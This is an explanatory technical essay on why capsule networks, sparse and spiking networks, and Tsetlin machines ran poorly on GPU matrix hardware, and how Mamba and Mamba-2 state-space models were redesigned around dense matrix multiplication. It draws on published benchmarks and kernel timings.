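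Barham and Isard tried an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, and an hour of searching produced a kernel eight times slower than well-tuned code. For the capsule operation, however, Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat a hand-tuned CUDA version. A 2019 compiler could produce a good capsule kernel, but a full model contains many kernels, and changing a layer's size can require a new search. At 17 minutes each, 20 kernels would take nearly six hours, a long delay for a researcher who wants to try a small change.

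The easiest solution in both PyTorch and TensorFlow, Google's older framework, was to build the capsule operation out of standard ones. It was also the fastest, because the standard kernels were so well tuned, even though it meant copying, rearranging and writing to memory about a hundred times more data than necessary. For example, in a layer with a 3 by 3 window and 32 kinds of capsule, the program first copies out the patch of capsules under each position of the window so that it can use a standard matrix multiplication. Most capsules therefore get copied nine times. The program then writes every product to memory and reads them all back to add them up. Each output capsule is the sum of 9 × 32 = 288 products, so the program writes 288 values where a purpose-built kernel could keep a running total and write one.

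Routing makes such savings harder, because each round needs the individual products again. A purpose-built kernel would have to store them or recompute them.

### Fixed kernels and programming languages

Barham and Isard argue that the problem goes beyond missing kernels. Accelerators are hard to program well, so compiler writers focus on a few large kernels. Each kernel requires its data in a particular order in memory. Compilers such as XLA and TVM choose a fixed order for compute-heavy operations like convolution and add steps elsewhere to rearrange the data, instead of looking for the best order for the whole program. Researchers who try unusual number formats face similar limits.

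Programming languages then adapt to the kernels. Researchers write Python code that calls the large operations by name, and language features that don't match those operations are hard to support. Barham and Isard give the example of naming the dimensions of a table of numbers, such as "height" and "channel", so that a program need not depend on their order. This is awkward to build because the kernels do depend on the order. Because few programs use named dimensions, compiler writers have little reason to support them. Barham and Isard propose languages in which researchers can write kernels directly, with compilers that quickly produce adequate code and, after a longer search, code that runs close to the chip's peak speed.

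A Princeton student project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018), gives an idea of how much speed capsule networks lost to poor software. Nair and Jiang started from the most popular PyTorch version of the digit network and trained it on one GTX 1080 Ti gaming card. They made training 2.2 times as fast without any new kernels by rewriting inefficient PyTorch code, for example by replacing eight convolutions with a single larger one. Adding compiled kernels brought the total speedup for classifying digits with the trained network to 3.8 times. The compiled kernels did not speed up training, because the compiler's kernels for calculating weight adjustments were slow or missing, and its search hung on the capsule convolution.

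Nair and Jiang also found mistakes in two of the three most popular PyTorch implementations. Their own description of routing appears to contain a mistake too, since the shares add up to 1 across the lower capsules instead of the higher ones. People who judged capsules in 2018 using downloaded code may therefore have tested an incorrect implementation.

Compilers soon improved. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) presented a compiler that needs only the mathematical definition of an operation. It matched or beat PyTorch and three other compilers on all ten operations tested, including capsule convolution. However, that test ran on an Intel processor, and the main difficulty with capsules had never been running them on that kind of hardware. Ansor also could not use a GPU's matrix units.

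### Evidence against the idea itself

The first results with capsules were promising. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues' network misclassified 0.25 percent of the test images, compared with 0.39 percent for a convolutional network with four times as many weights. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the capsule network's error rate was 5.2 percent and the convolutional network's was 8.1 percent. Sabour and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on ordinary digits and tested them on affNIST, a set of slightly rotated and stretched digits. The capsule network classified 79 percent correctly, compared with 66 percent for the convolutional network.

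Colour photographs were harder for capsule networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6 percent, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues blamed the varied backgrounds, because capsules work best when they can account for everything in the image. They compared capsule research to research on recurrent networks for speech recognition in the early 2000s, and expected capsules to need many more small insights to overtake a mature technology.

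Those insights did not lead to competitive results on large datasets. Mitterreiter and colleagues report that the best capsule design on ImageNet, from 2019, classified 60 percent of photographs correctly on its first guess, while the best Transformer and convolutional networks reached about 90 percent. Those networks came two or three years later, and the comparison does not control for data or computing power, so it doesn't show whether capsule networks did worse because the idea was flawed or because it received too little investment.

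Their own experiments are more informative because they examine the network's internal behavior. The researchers trained 121 capsule architectures of different sizes on affNIST and CIFAR-10 to test two assumptions: that each capsule represents a particular visual entity regardless of viewpoint, and that routing assembles parts into wholes differently for different images. Neither assumption held. In a network with five capsule layers, every first-layer capsule was active for every image, so none represented a part that only some digits have. Rotating, scaling or shifting an image changed the lengths of the capsule vectors, although only their directions should have changed. Routes also hardly varied between images. By the researchers' measure, a capsule in the second or third layer had fewer than two effective destinations.

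Many capsules also stopped working during training. In the fourth layer, 63 percent were "dead": their activity stayed close to zero for all images. In other networks the figure reached 84 percent. Mitterreiter and colleagues trace this to gradient descent. The adjustment to a capsule's weights is proportional to the capsule's activity, and the signal that could raise its activity is proportional to the weights. Once both are near zero, neither can recover. The training objective keeps capsules in the last layer active because it acts on them directly, but it does not act directly on the middle layers. Adding layers therefore adds dead capsules, which helps to explain why capsule networks do not scale.

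The most damaging result is that networks with fixed, equal shares classified images more accurately than networks with routing by agreement. The more accurate networks also suit the GPU better, because fixed shares turn a capsule layer into one large matrix multiplication.

The original paper has mixed evidence on whether routing helps. A single round of routing uses equal shares, because all scores start at 0. On MNIST, three rounds did no better than one (0.35 against 0.34 percent errors) unless the network also learned to redraw the digit, in which case they reduced the error rate from 0.29 to 0.25 percent. On overlapping digits, three rounds reduced it from 7.5 to 5.2 percent. Routing may therefore help separate overlapping objects, even if it does little for ordinary classification.

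Other researchers questioned the advantage on distorted images. Gu, Tresp and Hu examined the parts of the design separately in *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021). According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, the study found that parts that helped with one task hurt another, and that capsule networks were not generally better than a well-chosen convolutional network. Gu and Tresp had earlier found that removing routing made capsule networks more robust to rotation and stretching. The 13-point lead on affNIST may therefore be due as much to the convolutional network that Sabour and colleagues chose for comparison as to capsules.

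### How much the hardware explains

Slow software cannot explain the failures on small images. With Nair and Jiang's improved code, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images took about a minute on a gaming card, and Mitterreiter and colleagues were able to train 121 architectures. A faster kernel would have shortened training but would not have prevented the dead capsules. The installed base of hardware also explains little, since researchers could study capsules on the GPUs they already had.

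At larger scales the causes are harder to separate. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) attributes the failure to apply capsules to datasets as large as ImageNet to the complexity of routing. That complexity is partly extra arithmetic and partly arithmetic that GPUs do slowly. In terms of the break-even rule, capsules had a high efficiency penalty and an algorithmic advantage below 1 compared with attention, so better kernels alone could not have made them take less computing time than attention.

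Slow experiments may have kept researchers from finding a better routing rule, and good kernels might have helped them find one. Mitterreiter and colleagues concentrate on the original routing algorithm, though they expect similar problems in others that use a softmax. But researchers did try many variants, and the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) covers a series of later routing algorithms. The same argument could also be used to excuse almost any failed method. Barham and Isard showed that unusual operations were hard to try, which is a real obstacle to new ideas whether or not capsules were a good one.

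Some theoretical work on routing continues. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) rewrites routing in matrix form, as a type of gradient method, to study whether its repeated rounds converge. The matrix form does not let routing run as one large matrix multiplication. A direct test of the hardware explanation would be to write well-tuned kernels for several routing rules and train them on ImageNet with the same computing budget as a convolutional network and a capsule network with fixed shares. If fixed shares again outperformed the routing rules, the problem would be routing itself, which better chips would not fix.

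## Sparse networks, spiking networks and logic-based learners

Sparse networks, spiking networks and Tsetlin machines try to avoid most of the matrix multiplication in standard neural networks. Sparse networks skip every weight that is zero, spiking networks compute only when a neuron fires, and Tsetlin machines learn logical rules instead of weights. In theory, each saves a lot of arithmetic, and researchers have now timed all three on real hardware. Sparse networks and Tsetlin machines also appeal to people who want AI systems they can inspect.

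### Why zeros save so little time

If 90 percent of the entries in a weight matrix are zero, scattered at random, a program that skips them does a tenth of the multiplications. On a GPU, though, it would run less than ten times faster, and it might well be slower than a program that multiplies everything.

In a dense matrix, a number's place in memory gives its row and column. A sparse matrix has to store each non-zero value with its position. For each non-zero value, the program reads the position, fetches the matching input, multiplies it by the value and adds the result to a running sum. These inputs are scattered in memory, but a GPU reads fastest from consecutive addresses. Some rows also have more non-zeros than others, so processors with less work finish early and have to wait.

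The bigger loss is that the matrix units sit idle. They accept only small dense blocks, and scattered zeros rarely leave a whole block empty. With 90 percent zeros, about 19 percent of 4 by 4 blocks contain only zeros, and practically no 16 by 16 blocks do. A program can send nearly the whole matrix to the matrix units, zeros included, but this saves almost no arithmetic. It can instead skip the zeros by using the chip's ordinary cores, where a calculation on Nvidia's Rubin GPU takes about 31 times as long. At 90 percent zeros, the program then does a tenth of the arithmetic but takes about three times as long as the dense version. Even a perfect kernel would need about 97 percent zeros to match the speed of the dense version.

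Memory speed limits text generation, however, so the number of bytes matters more than the number of calculations. If each nonzero weight takes 16 bits and its position takes another 16, a matrix with 90 percent zeros needs a fifth of the space of the full matrix, and the program could run up to five times faster. At 50 percent zeros, the positions take as much space as the zeros they replace, so the matrix is no smaller.

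Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, report that no earlier GPU kernel beat Nvidia's dense library, cuBLAS, when around 50 percent of the weights were zero. Their own kernel was faster than cuBLAS on an H100. It packs most of the non-zeros into a regular pattern that the matrix units accept, moves another 18 percent into empty slots, and records each move in a few bits. The ordinary cores undo these moves for one tile while the matrix units process another. The kernel is faster only when generating text in small batches. On long prompts, which involve much more arithmetic per weight, it is slower than cuBLAS.

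Lu and colleagues focus on 50 percent zeros because trained language models do not tolerate many more. They compare two methods of pruning, which sets a trained model's less important weights to zero. The table gives the better of the two results for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Weights set to zero | Position of the zeros | Perplexity |
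|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.47 |
| 50% | anywhere | 6.88 |
| 50% | two in every four | 11.3 |
| 60% | anywhere | 10.4 |
| 70% | anywhere | 68.8 |

The model is close to useless with 70 percent of its weights set to zero, but skipping zeros in heavy arithmetic would save time only at 97 percent. Faster sparse kernels therefore cannot solve the accuracy problem for networks pruned after training.

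### The break-even rule applied to one layer

A network that is sparse from the start of training can have more zeros. In *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models*, Xia, Lion and colleagues (2026) train each weight matrix as the sum of two parts. One is the product of two thin dense matrices, which together need far fewer multiplications than a single large one. The other is a sparse correction matrix that is about 95 percent zeros.

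They timed a layer of 2,048 by 5,632 weights on a Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation GPU. The thin matrices need about 20 percent of the dense layer's multiplications and the corrections 5 percent, so the algorithmic advantage, a, is about 3.9. With scattered corrections and PyTorch's standard sparse routine, the layer took 37.3 times as long as the dense one, although its weights filled less than half the memory. With the corrections grouped into blocks of 64 by 64 and a custom kernel, it ran 2.33 times as fast as the dense layer. The efficiency penalty, h, can be calculated from these measurements, because running time relative to the dense layer equals h divided by a.

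| | Scattered corrections, standard routine | 64 by 64 blocks, custom kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic advantage (a) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Time compared with dense | 37.3 | 0.43 |
| Efficiency penalty (h) | 147 | 1.7 |

If the dense layer cost $1 million a year to run, the scattered version would cost $37.3 million and the block version about $430,000, for the same number of multiplications.

Speed depends on both the arrangement of the non-zeros and the software. PyTorch's routine for block-sparse matrices was slower than dense multiplication at every block size tested, so without the custom kernel the blocks would have looked like a failure. Block size also mattered, and 16 by 16 blocks with the custom kernel were only 1.49 times as fast as dense multiplication. A capable AI could write such kernels with little effort. Rearranging the non-zeros is harder, because the network has to learn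 with the blocks in place. When Xia and colleagues forced 16 by 16 blocks onto a model trained with scattered zeros, its perplexity rose from 14 to about 1,500 at the smallest model size they tried.

The speed test used random weights, so using a value of 3.9 means assuming that a trained layer of this shape would work as well as the dense layer. Xia and colleagues did train models of up to 1.7 billion weights this way, and report a better balance of quality, memory and speed than with the other compression methods they tested.

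### Zeros in the activations

Zeros can also appear in the activations, the numbers that a network's neurons output for a particular input. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, added a small penalty for non-zero activations during training. More than 99 percent of the activations in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a Transformer's weights, became zero. A model with 2 billion weights averaged 48.8 percent accuracy on seven tests, compared with 49.1 percent for its dense counterpart. With purpose-built kernels on H100s, the sparse model processed text 20.5 percent faster and used 17 percent less energy per token.

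That is a small gain for 99 percent zeros. Each feed-forward layer has three weight matrices, and the program must run one in full to find which neurons are active, so it can skip at most two thirds of the layer's arithmetic. In larger models these layers account for over 80 percent of all arithmetic, so skipping two thirds of their share would roughly double the speed. The limit on the speedup is probably lower for a model of this size.

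Differences in the amount of work per token explain little of the remaining loss. Some tokens activate over ten times as many neurons as the average, but Cetin and colleagues found that this had only a limited effect on speed because their kernel processes many tokens at once. A lack of expertise is also an unlikely explanation, since Nvidia engineers helped write the kernels.

### Two non-zeros in every four

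Nvidia handles irregularity by restricting the pattern in advance. In every group of four neighbouring weights, at most two may be non-zero. The chip stores these two with a 2-bit position for each, and the matrix unit uses the positions to select the matching inputs. Every group takes up the same space, so memory access stays regular and the matrix unit stays fully used. According to Lu and colleagues, Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300 series have the necessary hardware.

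In theory, two-in-four sparsity doubles the speed of multiplication, and large multiplications get the full speedup in practice. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports tests on an A100 with layers from a small Llama model, using 8-bit integers. Two-in-four sparsity was 1.16 times as fast as dense multiplication with 64 tokens at once and twice as fast with 8,192. A milder pattern, with six non-zeros in every eight values, ranged from 0.81 times the dense speed with 64 tokens to 1.4 times with 8,192.

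The fixed pattern reduces accuracy because important weights are not evenly distributed, two to a group. In the Llama test, it raised perplexity to 11.3, while the same number of freely placed zeros raised it only to 6.88. Further training can recover some of the lost accuracy. *SparseForge* (2026) describes a method that introduces the pattern gradually, and reports competitive quality, faster execution and lower memory use for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on an Nvidia H800.

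Two-in-four sparsity also competes with quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) compares the two and cites the release notes in which LLM Compressor, a tool for shrinking language models, dropped its two-in-four formats. Dedicated circuits in the most widely used AI chips were not enough to keep the method supported in this tool, though one tool's decision does not establish whether the method is still worth using.

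### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model skips much larger pieces of the network. Each expert layer contains several separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Patel and Singh give the example of Mixtral 8×7B, which has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. It does about 3.6 times fewer multiplications than a dense model of the same total size.

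The router assigns tokens to experts irregularly, but each expert does ordinary dense matrix multiplication. The program sorts the tokens by expert, multiplies each group by its expert's weight matrices, and puts the results back in order. Mixtral uses two of eight experts per token, so a batch of 512 tokens gives each expert about 128, enough to fill a GPU tile 128 rows high.

The size of the saving depends on the number of users. With one user, the chip reads only the chosen experts' weights at each step, so nearly all of the saving remains. With 16 users, if the router chose at random, each expert would have a 99 percent chance of receiving at least one token. The chip would then read almost all 46.7 billion weights and use each one only a few times. With hundreds of users, each expert receives enough tokens to keep the matrix units busy.

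Every expert also has to stay in memory. Mixtral's weights take up 93.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold, and spreading experts over several chips adds communication. DeepSeek-V3 and many other large models use the design anyway. Its sparsity comes from skipping whole experts, and each expert is large enough for the hardware to process as a dense network.

### Networks sparse enough to read

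People who want to interpret a network need sparsity among its individual weights, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. Mixture-of-experts models don't provide this, since nearly all the weights inside each expert are non-zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on Python code, leaving as few as one weight in 1,000 non-zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, gradually reducing the number kept.

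The OpenAI researchers then removed every part that a model did not need for a given simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text equally well. One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to follow every step.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of that is waste that better methods might remove, since many neurons stop working during training. Gao and colleagues suggest that sparse kernels could also help, but these would require a new training procedure too, because the present one keeps dense records for every weight, including the zeros. They think networks with scattered non-zero weights are unlikely ever to be nearly as efficient as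 dense ones.

More efficient computation would not solve the other problem, that readability has not scaled. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is very few for a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the same limit a year later. Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models as readable counterparts of existing dense ones, which would avoid the need to replace the dense models.

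### How a spiking neuron works

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number every time the network runs, whereas a spiking neuron outputs either nothing or a brief pulse called a spike. The spiking neuron keeps a running total that decays a little at each time step. Each incoming spike adds the weight of its connection to the total, and when the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires and resets the total to zero.

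Suppose that a neuron keeps 90 percent of its total from one step to the next, its threshold is 1, and each incoming spike adds 0.6. One spike raises the total from 0 to 0.6. If another arrives at the next step, the total reaches 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14 and the neuron fires. If the second spike comes four or more steps after the first, the total has fallen below 0.4, so adding 0.6 does not reach the threshold and the neuron does not fire.

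Spiking networks save work because they only add a weight when a spike arrives, without multiplying, and silent neurons create no work for the neurons after them. A GPU benefits little because the usual program updates every neuron's total at every time step, whether or not a spike arrived, and must run the time steps in order.

Spiking networks are also harder to train. Firing is a sudden jump, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output, and gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Patel and Singh describe two solutions. Engineers can convert a trained ordinary network into a spiking one, though the converted network usually needs many time steps to approximate the original outputs. They can also train the spiking network directly, replacing the jump with a smooth curve when calculating weight adjustments.

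Neuromorphic chips suit such networks better because they keep each neuron's state next to its weights and do work only when a spike arrives. Intel's Loihi 2 research chip holds up to 1 million neurons and 120 million connections. In 2024, Intel installed Hala Point, a system with 1,152 of these chips, at Sandia National Laboratories.

### Spiking language models on real machines

Spiking models run poorly on GPUs. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model of 194 million weights with a GPT-2 model of 201 million on the same gaming GPU. The spiking model generated a quarter as many tokens per second and used about three times as much energy per token. GPT-2 ran 3.7 times as fast on the GPU as on a CPU, but the spiking model ran only 1.15 times as fast, which implies that it was only about 20 percent slower than GPT-2 on the CPU. Most of the fourfold gap therefore comes from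 a poor fit between the spiking program and the GPU.

Specialised hardware gives better results. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites tests on Loihi 2 chips and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) uses measurements from 24 Loihi chips to estimate the benefit of sparser model activity.

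| Model | Hardware | Baseline | Speed | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with weights of −1, 0 or 1 | several Loihi 2 chips | small GPUs for edge devices | up to 4 times as fast | up to 10 times less | *SpikeMLLM* |
| Spiking model, 1.5 billion weights | FPGA | GPU | 2.2 times as fast | 19.8 times as efficient | *SpikeMLLM* |
| Sparse model, 370 million weights (estimate) | 24 Loihi chips | dense version on the same chips | 3.5 times as fast on prompts, 5.4 in generation | 3.5 and 5.4 times less | *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* |
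| Spiking model, 194 million weights | gaming GPU | GPT-2 on the same GPU | a quarter as fast | about 3 times more | *SymbolicLight V1* |

The Loihi 2 result is weaker evidence for spiking than it looks. Its baseline is a small GPU of the kind used in portable devices, which is much less powerful than a data-centre GPU serving hundreds of users. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) also notes that the model sends 16-bit activations, so its neurons transmit much more than the presence or absence of a spike. Some of the saving may come from storing the weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. IBM's NorthPole chip does this without spikes, and Patel and Singh put its energy efficiency on image recognition at up to five times that of an H100.

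Many other energy figures are estimates based on the number of spikes. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) warns that these estimates omit the energy used to update neurons between spikes, which can dominate on some chips, and that its own figures do not establish an advantage over ordinary networks. Measurements of a whole system can also differ considerably from measurements of the chip alone. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a SpiNNaker2 chip ran each step of a small spiking network 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer processor or GPU. But exchanging data with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as it did on the ordinary machines, whose programs the researchers had not fully tuned.

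The savings may also shrink as models grow. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that spiking attention saves 85 percent of the energy in the smallest version of GPT-2 tested but only 65 percent in the largest, because larger models needed more time steps.

No spiking model comes close to a frontier language model. The 370-million-weight model performs about as well on standard tests as ordinary Transformers with 400 to 500 million weights, which are tiny by current standards. Patel and Singh conclude that no neuromorphic chip can run a frontier model, and that the largest spiking language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models companies deploy. If 370 million weights need 24 Loihi chips, a model with 70 billion would need about 4,500, four times as many as Hala Point has.

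Nobody has shown that a spiking network of that size can be as accurate as a Transformer, so more chips would not be enough. Training methods are the immediate obstacle. They are harder to improve because researchers mostly train spiking networks on GPUs, where each experiment takes longer than it would with an ordinary network.

### Tsetlin machines

The Tsetlin machine, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, is the furthest of these methods from a neural network. It learns rules called clauses, each of which joins several conditions with AND. In a text task, a condition can be that a word appears in a document or, with NOT, that it does not. A clause for recognising documents about space might be "vacuum AND vehicle AND NOT carpet". Several clauses vote on the answer, so different patterns can support the same conclusion, much as if OR joined them.

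Every possible condition in a clause has a counter, for example from 0 to 255, and the clause includes the condition only if its counter is above a threshold near the middle. Training changes the counters in three ways:

- When a clause correctly matches an example, training raises the counters of conditions that are true in it, and sometimes lowers the others.
- When a clause fails to match an example that it should match, training sometimes lowers counters, so that the clause drops conditions and becomes easier to satisfy.
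- When a clause matches an example that it should reject, training raises the counters of conditions that are false in it. Once one of them passes the threshold, the clause no longer matches.

For instance, if the clause "vacuum AND vehicle" matches an advertisement for car vacuum cleaners, training raises the counter for "NOT carpet". If that counter goes from 127 to 128, past the threshold of 127, the clause gains the condition and rejects the advertisement. None of this needs gradients or matrix multiplication.

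In *FastOmniTMAE*, Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used clauses to learn word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. They timed the same training job, with 44 words and 8,000 examples of each, on several machines.

| Machine | Training time |
|---|---|
| Desktop processor (Core i9), one thread | 58 seconds |
| Processor in the H100 server, one thread | 87 seconds |
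| FPGA board (ZCU104) | 120 seconds |
| Nvidia H100 GPU | 493 seconds |

The H100 took 5.6 times as long as one of the 224 threads of the processor beside it. Kadhim and colleagues explain that a GPU devotes most of its circuits to multiplying and adding fractional numbers. AND, OR and NOT operations use only its circuits for whole numbers and cannot use its matrix units.

This test may exaggerate the mismatch. The job had only 32 clauses, and a small job can leave most of a large GPU idle. Karpathy's rebuilt 1989 network, for example, trained more slowly on an A100 than on a laptop. Kadhim and colleagues report full GPU utilisation, but the standard utilisation reading shows only whether a kernel is running, not how much of the chip it uses. Training many words at once or writing better GPU code might narrow the gap.

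Changing the algorithm can also speed up training. The previous version had to add up the votes of all clauses before it could update any of them. Kadhim and colleagues updated each clause independently, which cut one training run from 1,709 seconds to 310 and slightly improved accuracy.

The method also doesn't need a GPU for this kind of work. At 87 seconds for 44 words, one processor thread could train a vocabulary of 40,000 words in about 22 hours, not counting the time to prepare examples. Each word trains separately, so training could run on many threads at once.

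The method's limited abilities are a greater obstacle than its speed. On five tests of word similarity, its scores had an average correlation of 0.54 with human judgements, about the same as Word2Vec (0.54) and FastText (0.55), two neural methods from the 2010s. All three give each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. A language model has to work out what words mean in context and write new text, which these experiments do not test.

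The model also becomes harder to read. With 40,000 words and their negations, each clause chooses among 80,000 conditions, and the trained clauses rely heavily on absent words. Unlike a rule with three conditions, a rule that lists thousands of missing words is not much easier for a person to check than a table of weights. The embeddings also use the counters of conditions that the clauses leave out.

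## State-space models redesigned for matrix hardware

State-space models carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, as attention does in a Transformer. Like capsule and spiking networks, they were at first poorly suited to GPUs. Their designers then changed the mathematics so that most of the computation became dense matrix multiplication. By late 2026, several of the largest open language models had replaced most of their attention layers with state-space layers or closely related layers.

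Attention scores every token against every earlier token, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs to score, and one of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion. To generate text, the model also stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token and rereads all of them at each step. This key-value cache grows with the text.

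A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state. For each token it computes:

new state = decay factor × old state + input

With a decay factor of 0.5 and inputs of 1, 2 and 4, the state starts at 1, moves to 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5, and then to 0.5 × 2.5 + 4 = 5.25. The cost per token stays the same however long the text is. In a real layer, the state h is a list of N numbers for each channel of the input x, and the model computes:

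h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

The list B_t sets how strongly the new input enters each part of the state, and C_t sets how strongly each part of the state affects the output y_t.

### Why a recurrence wastes a GPU

In a recurrence, each step needs the result of the previous one, so a GPU cannot finish token 500 before token 499, even though it has thousands of arithmetic units. A simple program also moves a lot of data for little arithmetic. To update one number in the state, it reads the old value, the decay factor and the input from memory, does one multiplication and one addition, and writes the new value back. With 16-bit numbers, that is two operations for 8 bytes moved, an arithmetic intensity of 0.25 operations per byte.

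Early state-space models avoided both problems by using the same decay factor, B and C for every token. The recurrence then becomes a convolution, which a GPU can compute for all tokens at once. But such a model cannot treat one token as important and the next as filler.

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) measured the effect of computing a model's parameters from the current token, which they call selection. One task required copying certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A model called S4, whose parameters are the same for every token, scored 18 percent. The same network with selection scored 97 percent. In a language model with about 350 million weights, selection lowered perplexity from 10.9 to 8.7.

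Selection was not a hard idea to think of, and earlier researchers had tried special cases of it. According to Gu and Dao, S4 and its successors kept their parameters fixed because nobody could compute the selective version efficiently. Researchers spent several years on a weaker version of the idea because it ran faster, which fits Hooker's argument well.

### Mamba's parallel scan

Gu and Dao made selection practical on the same GPUs through better programming. Their method, a parallel scan, merges several steps of the recurrence into one. Suppose a fourth input, 8, follows 1, 2 and 4. The GPU can process the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 8) at the same time, which gives 2.5 and 10. It then multiplies the 2.5 by 0.25, because the state halves at each of the two later steps, and adds the 10. The result is 10.625, the same as after four separate steps. With 1,024 tokens, the GPU needs about 20 rounds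 of merging instead of 1,024 steps.

The program also has to avoid moving the states through the GPU's main memory. Mamba keeps 16 numbers of state per channel, so the states for a whole text take up 16 times as much space as the layer's input. Gu and Dao wrote a single kernel that loads the parameters into the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory, runs the scan there and writes only the outputs back to main memory. The kernel recomputes the intermediate states for backpropagation instead of storing them, because recomputing them takes less time than moving them to and from main memory.

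The kernel was 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard scan in PyTorch. Mamba also generated text with four to five times the throughput of a Transformer of similar size, because without a key-value cache the GPU had room to serve more users at once. A group that tested selection with ordinary PyTorch code could easily have concluded that it was too slow to be useful. Inadequate software also affected two older rivals, RWKV and RetNet, in Gu and Dao's comparison. Their results for 8,000-token texts are missing because the available software ran out of memory or needed an unrealistic amount of computation.

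### The same engineering for attention

Tri Dao, one of Mamba's two designers, had already led similar work on attention. The standard program writes the whole table of attention scores to off-chip memory and reads it back to apply the softmax. For 16,384 tokens, the table has 268 million entries, which take up 537 megabytes at 16 bits each, and every layer has many such tables. *FlashAttention* (2022) describes a kernel that loads the keys and values in blocks and calculates the scores in on-chip memory. It keeps running totals for the softmax, so it never has to store the full table, and the result is exact.

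*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention ran two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch attention and that its memory use grows in proportion to sequence length. FlashAttention does not reduce the number of calculations, which still grows with the square of that length.

Researchers had already proposed many approximate forms of attention that needed fewer calculations. *FlashAttention* argues that these often failed to save time because their designers had ignored memory traffic. Once exact attention ran about as fast as the approximate forms, researchers had less reason to accept the errors of approximation. Expert programming can therefore strengthen the dominant method as well as its rivals, which then have to beat the improved version.

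### Rewriting the recurrence as matrix multiplication

Mamba's scan still ran on the GPU's ordinary cores, because it contains no matrix multiplication. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, removed this handicap with a second design, Mamba-2. They started from the fact that a recurrence of this kind is equivalent to multiplying the inputs by a table of decays. For a decay factor of 0.5 and inputs of 1, 2 and 4, the table is:

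| | Weight on input 1 | Weight on input 2 | Weight on input 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second token | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Third token | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25 |

The results match those of the recurrence, but the GPU can compute all three rows at once. In a full layer, each weight is the dot product of the later token's C and the earlier token's B, multiplied by the total decay between the two tokens. A single matrix multiplication gives all the dot products. The program multiplies these by the decays, entry by entry, and a second matrix multiplication applies the resulting weights to the inputs. This is almost the same procedure as attention, with C as the query, B as the key, and decay instead of the softmax.

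The matrix-multiplication form works only if all the numbers in the state share one table of decays. In Mamba, each number had its own decay factor, so each would have needed its own table. Dao and Gu therefore restricted the decay to one factor per token for each head, a group of channels that typically numbers 64 or 128.

With a full table, computation would again grow with the square of the text's length, so Mamba-2 cuts the text into blocks. It uses the table inside each block and passes only the state from one block to the next. If the first block holds the inputs 1 and 2, it passes on 2.5, and the second block computes 4 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5.25. The recurrence between blocks remains, but it is a negligible share of the computation.

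The new layer was two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan. It overtook FlashAttention-2, an improved version of the attention kernel, at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. At 16,384 tokens with a state size of 64, attention needs 25 to 65 times as many calculations as the layer, depending on the block length. By the break-even rule, each of the layer's calculations therefore took roughly 4 to 11 times as long as one of attention's. The reduction in calculations more than made up for this, and that reduction grew with the length of the text.

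Dao and Gu warn that a whole Mamba-2 model may train more slowly than a Transformer on texts as short as 2,000 tokens, because half of a Transformer's layers are feed-forward layers, which consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication.

### What the restriction cost

Dao and Gu say that sharing one decay factor slightly reduces what the model can compute. On their language tests, Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion weights still averaged 60.2 percent, compared with 59.9 for Mamba and 60.2 for a Transformer trained on the same data. The faster algorithm allowed a state eight times as large with little slowdown, which probably made up for the restriction.

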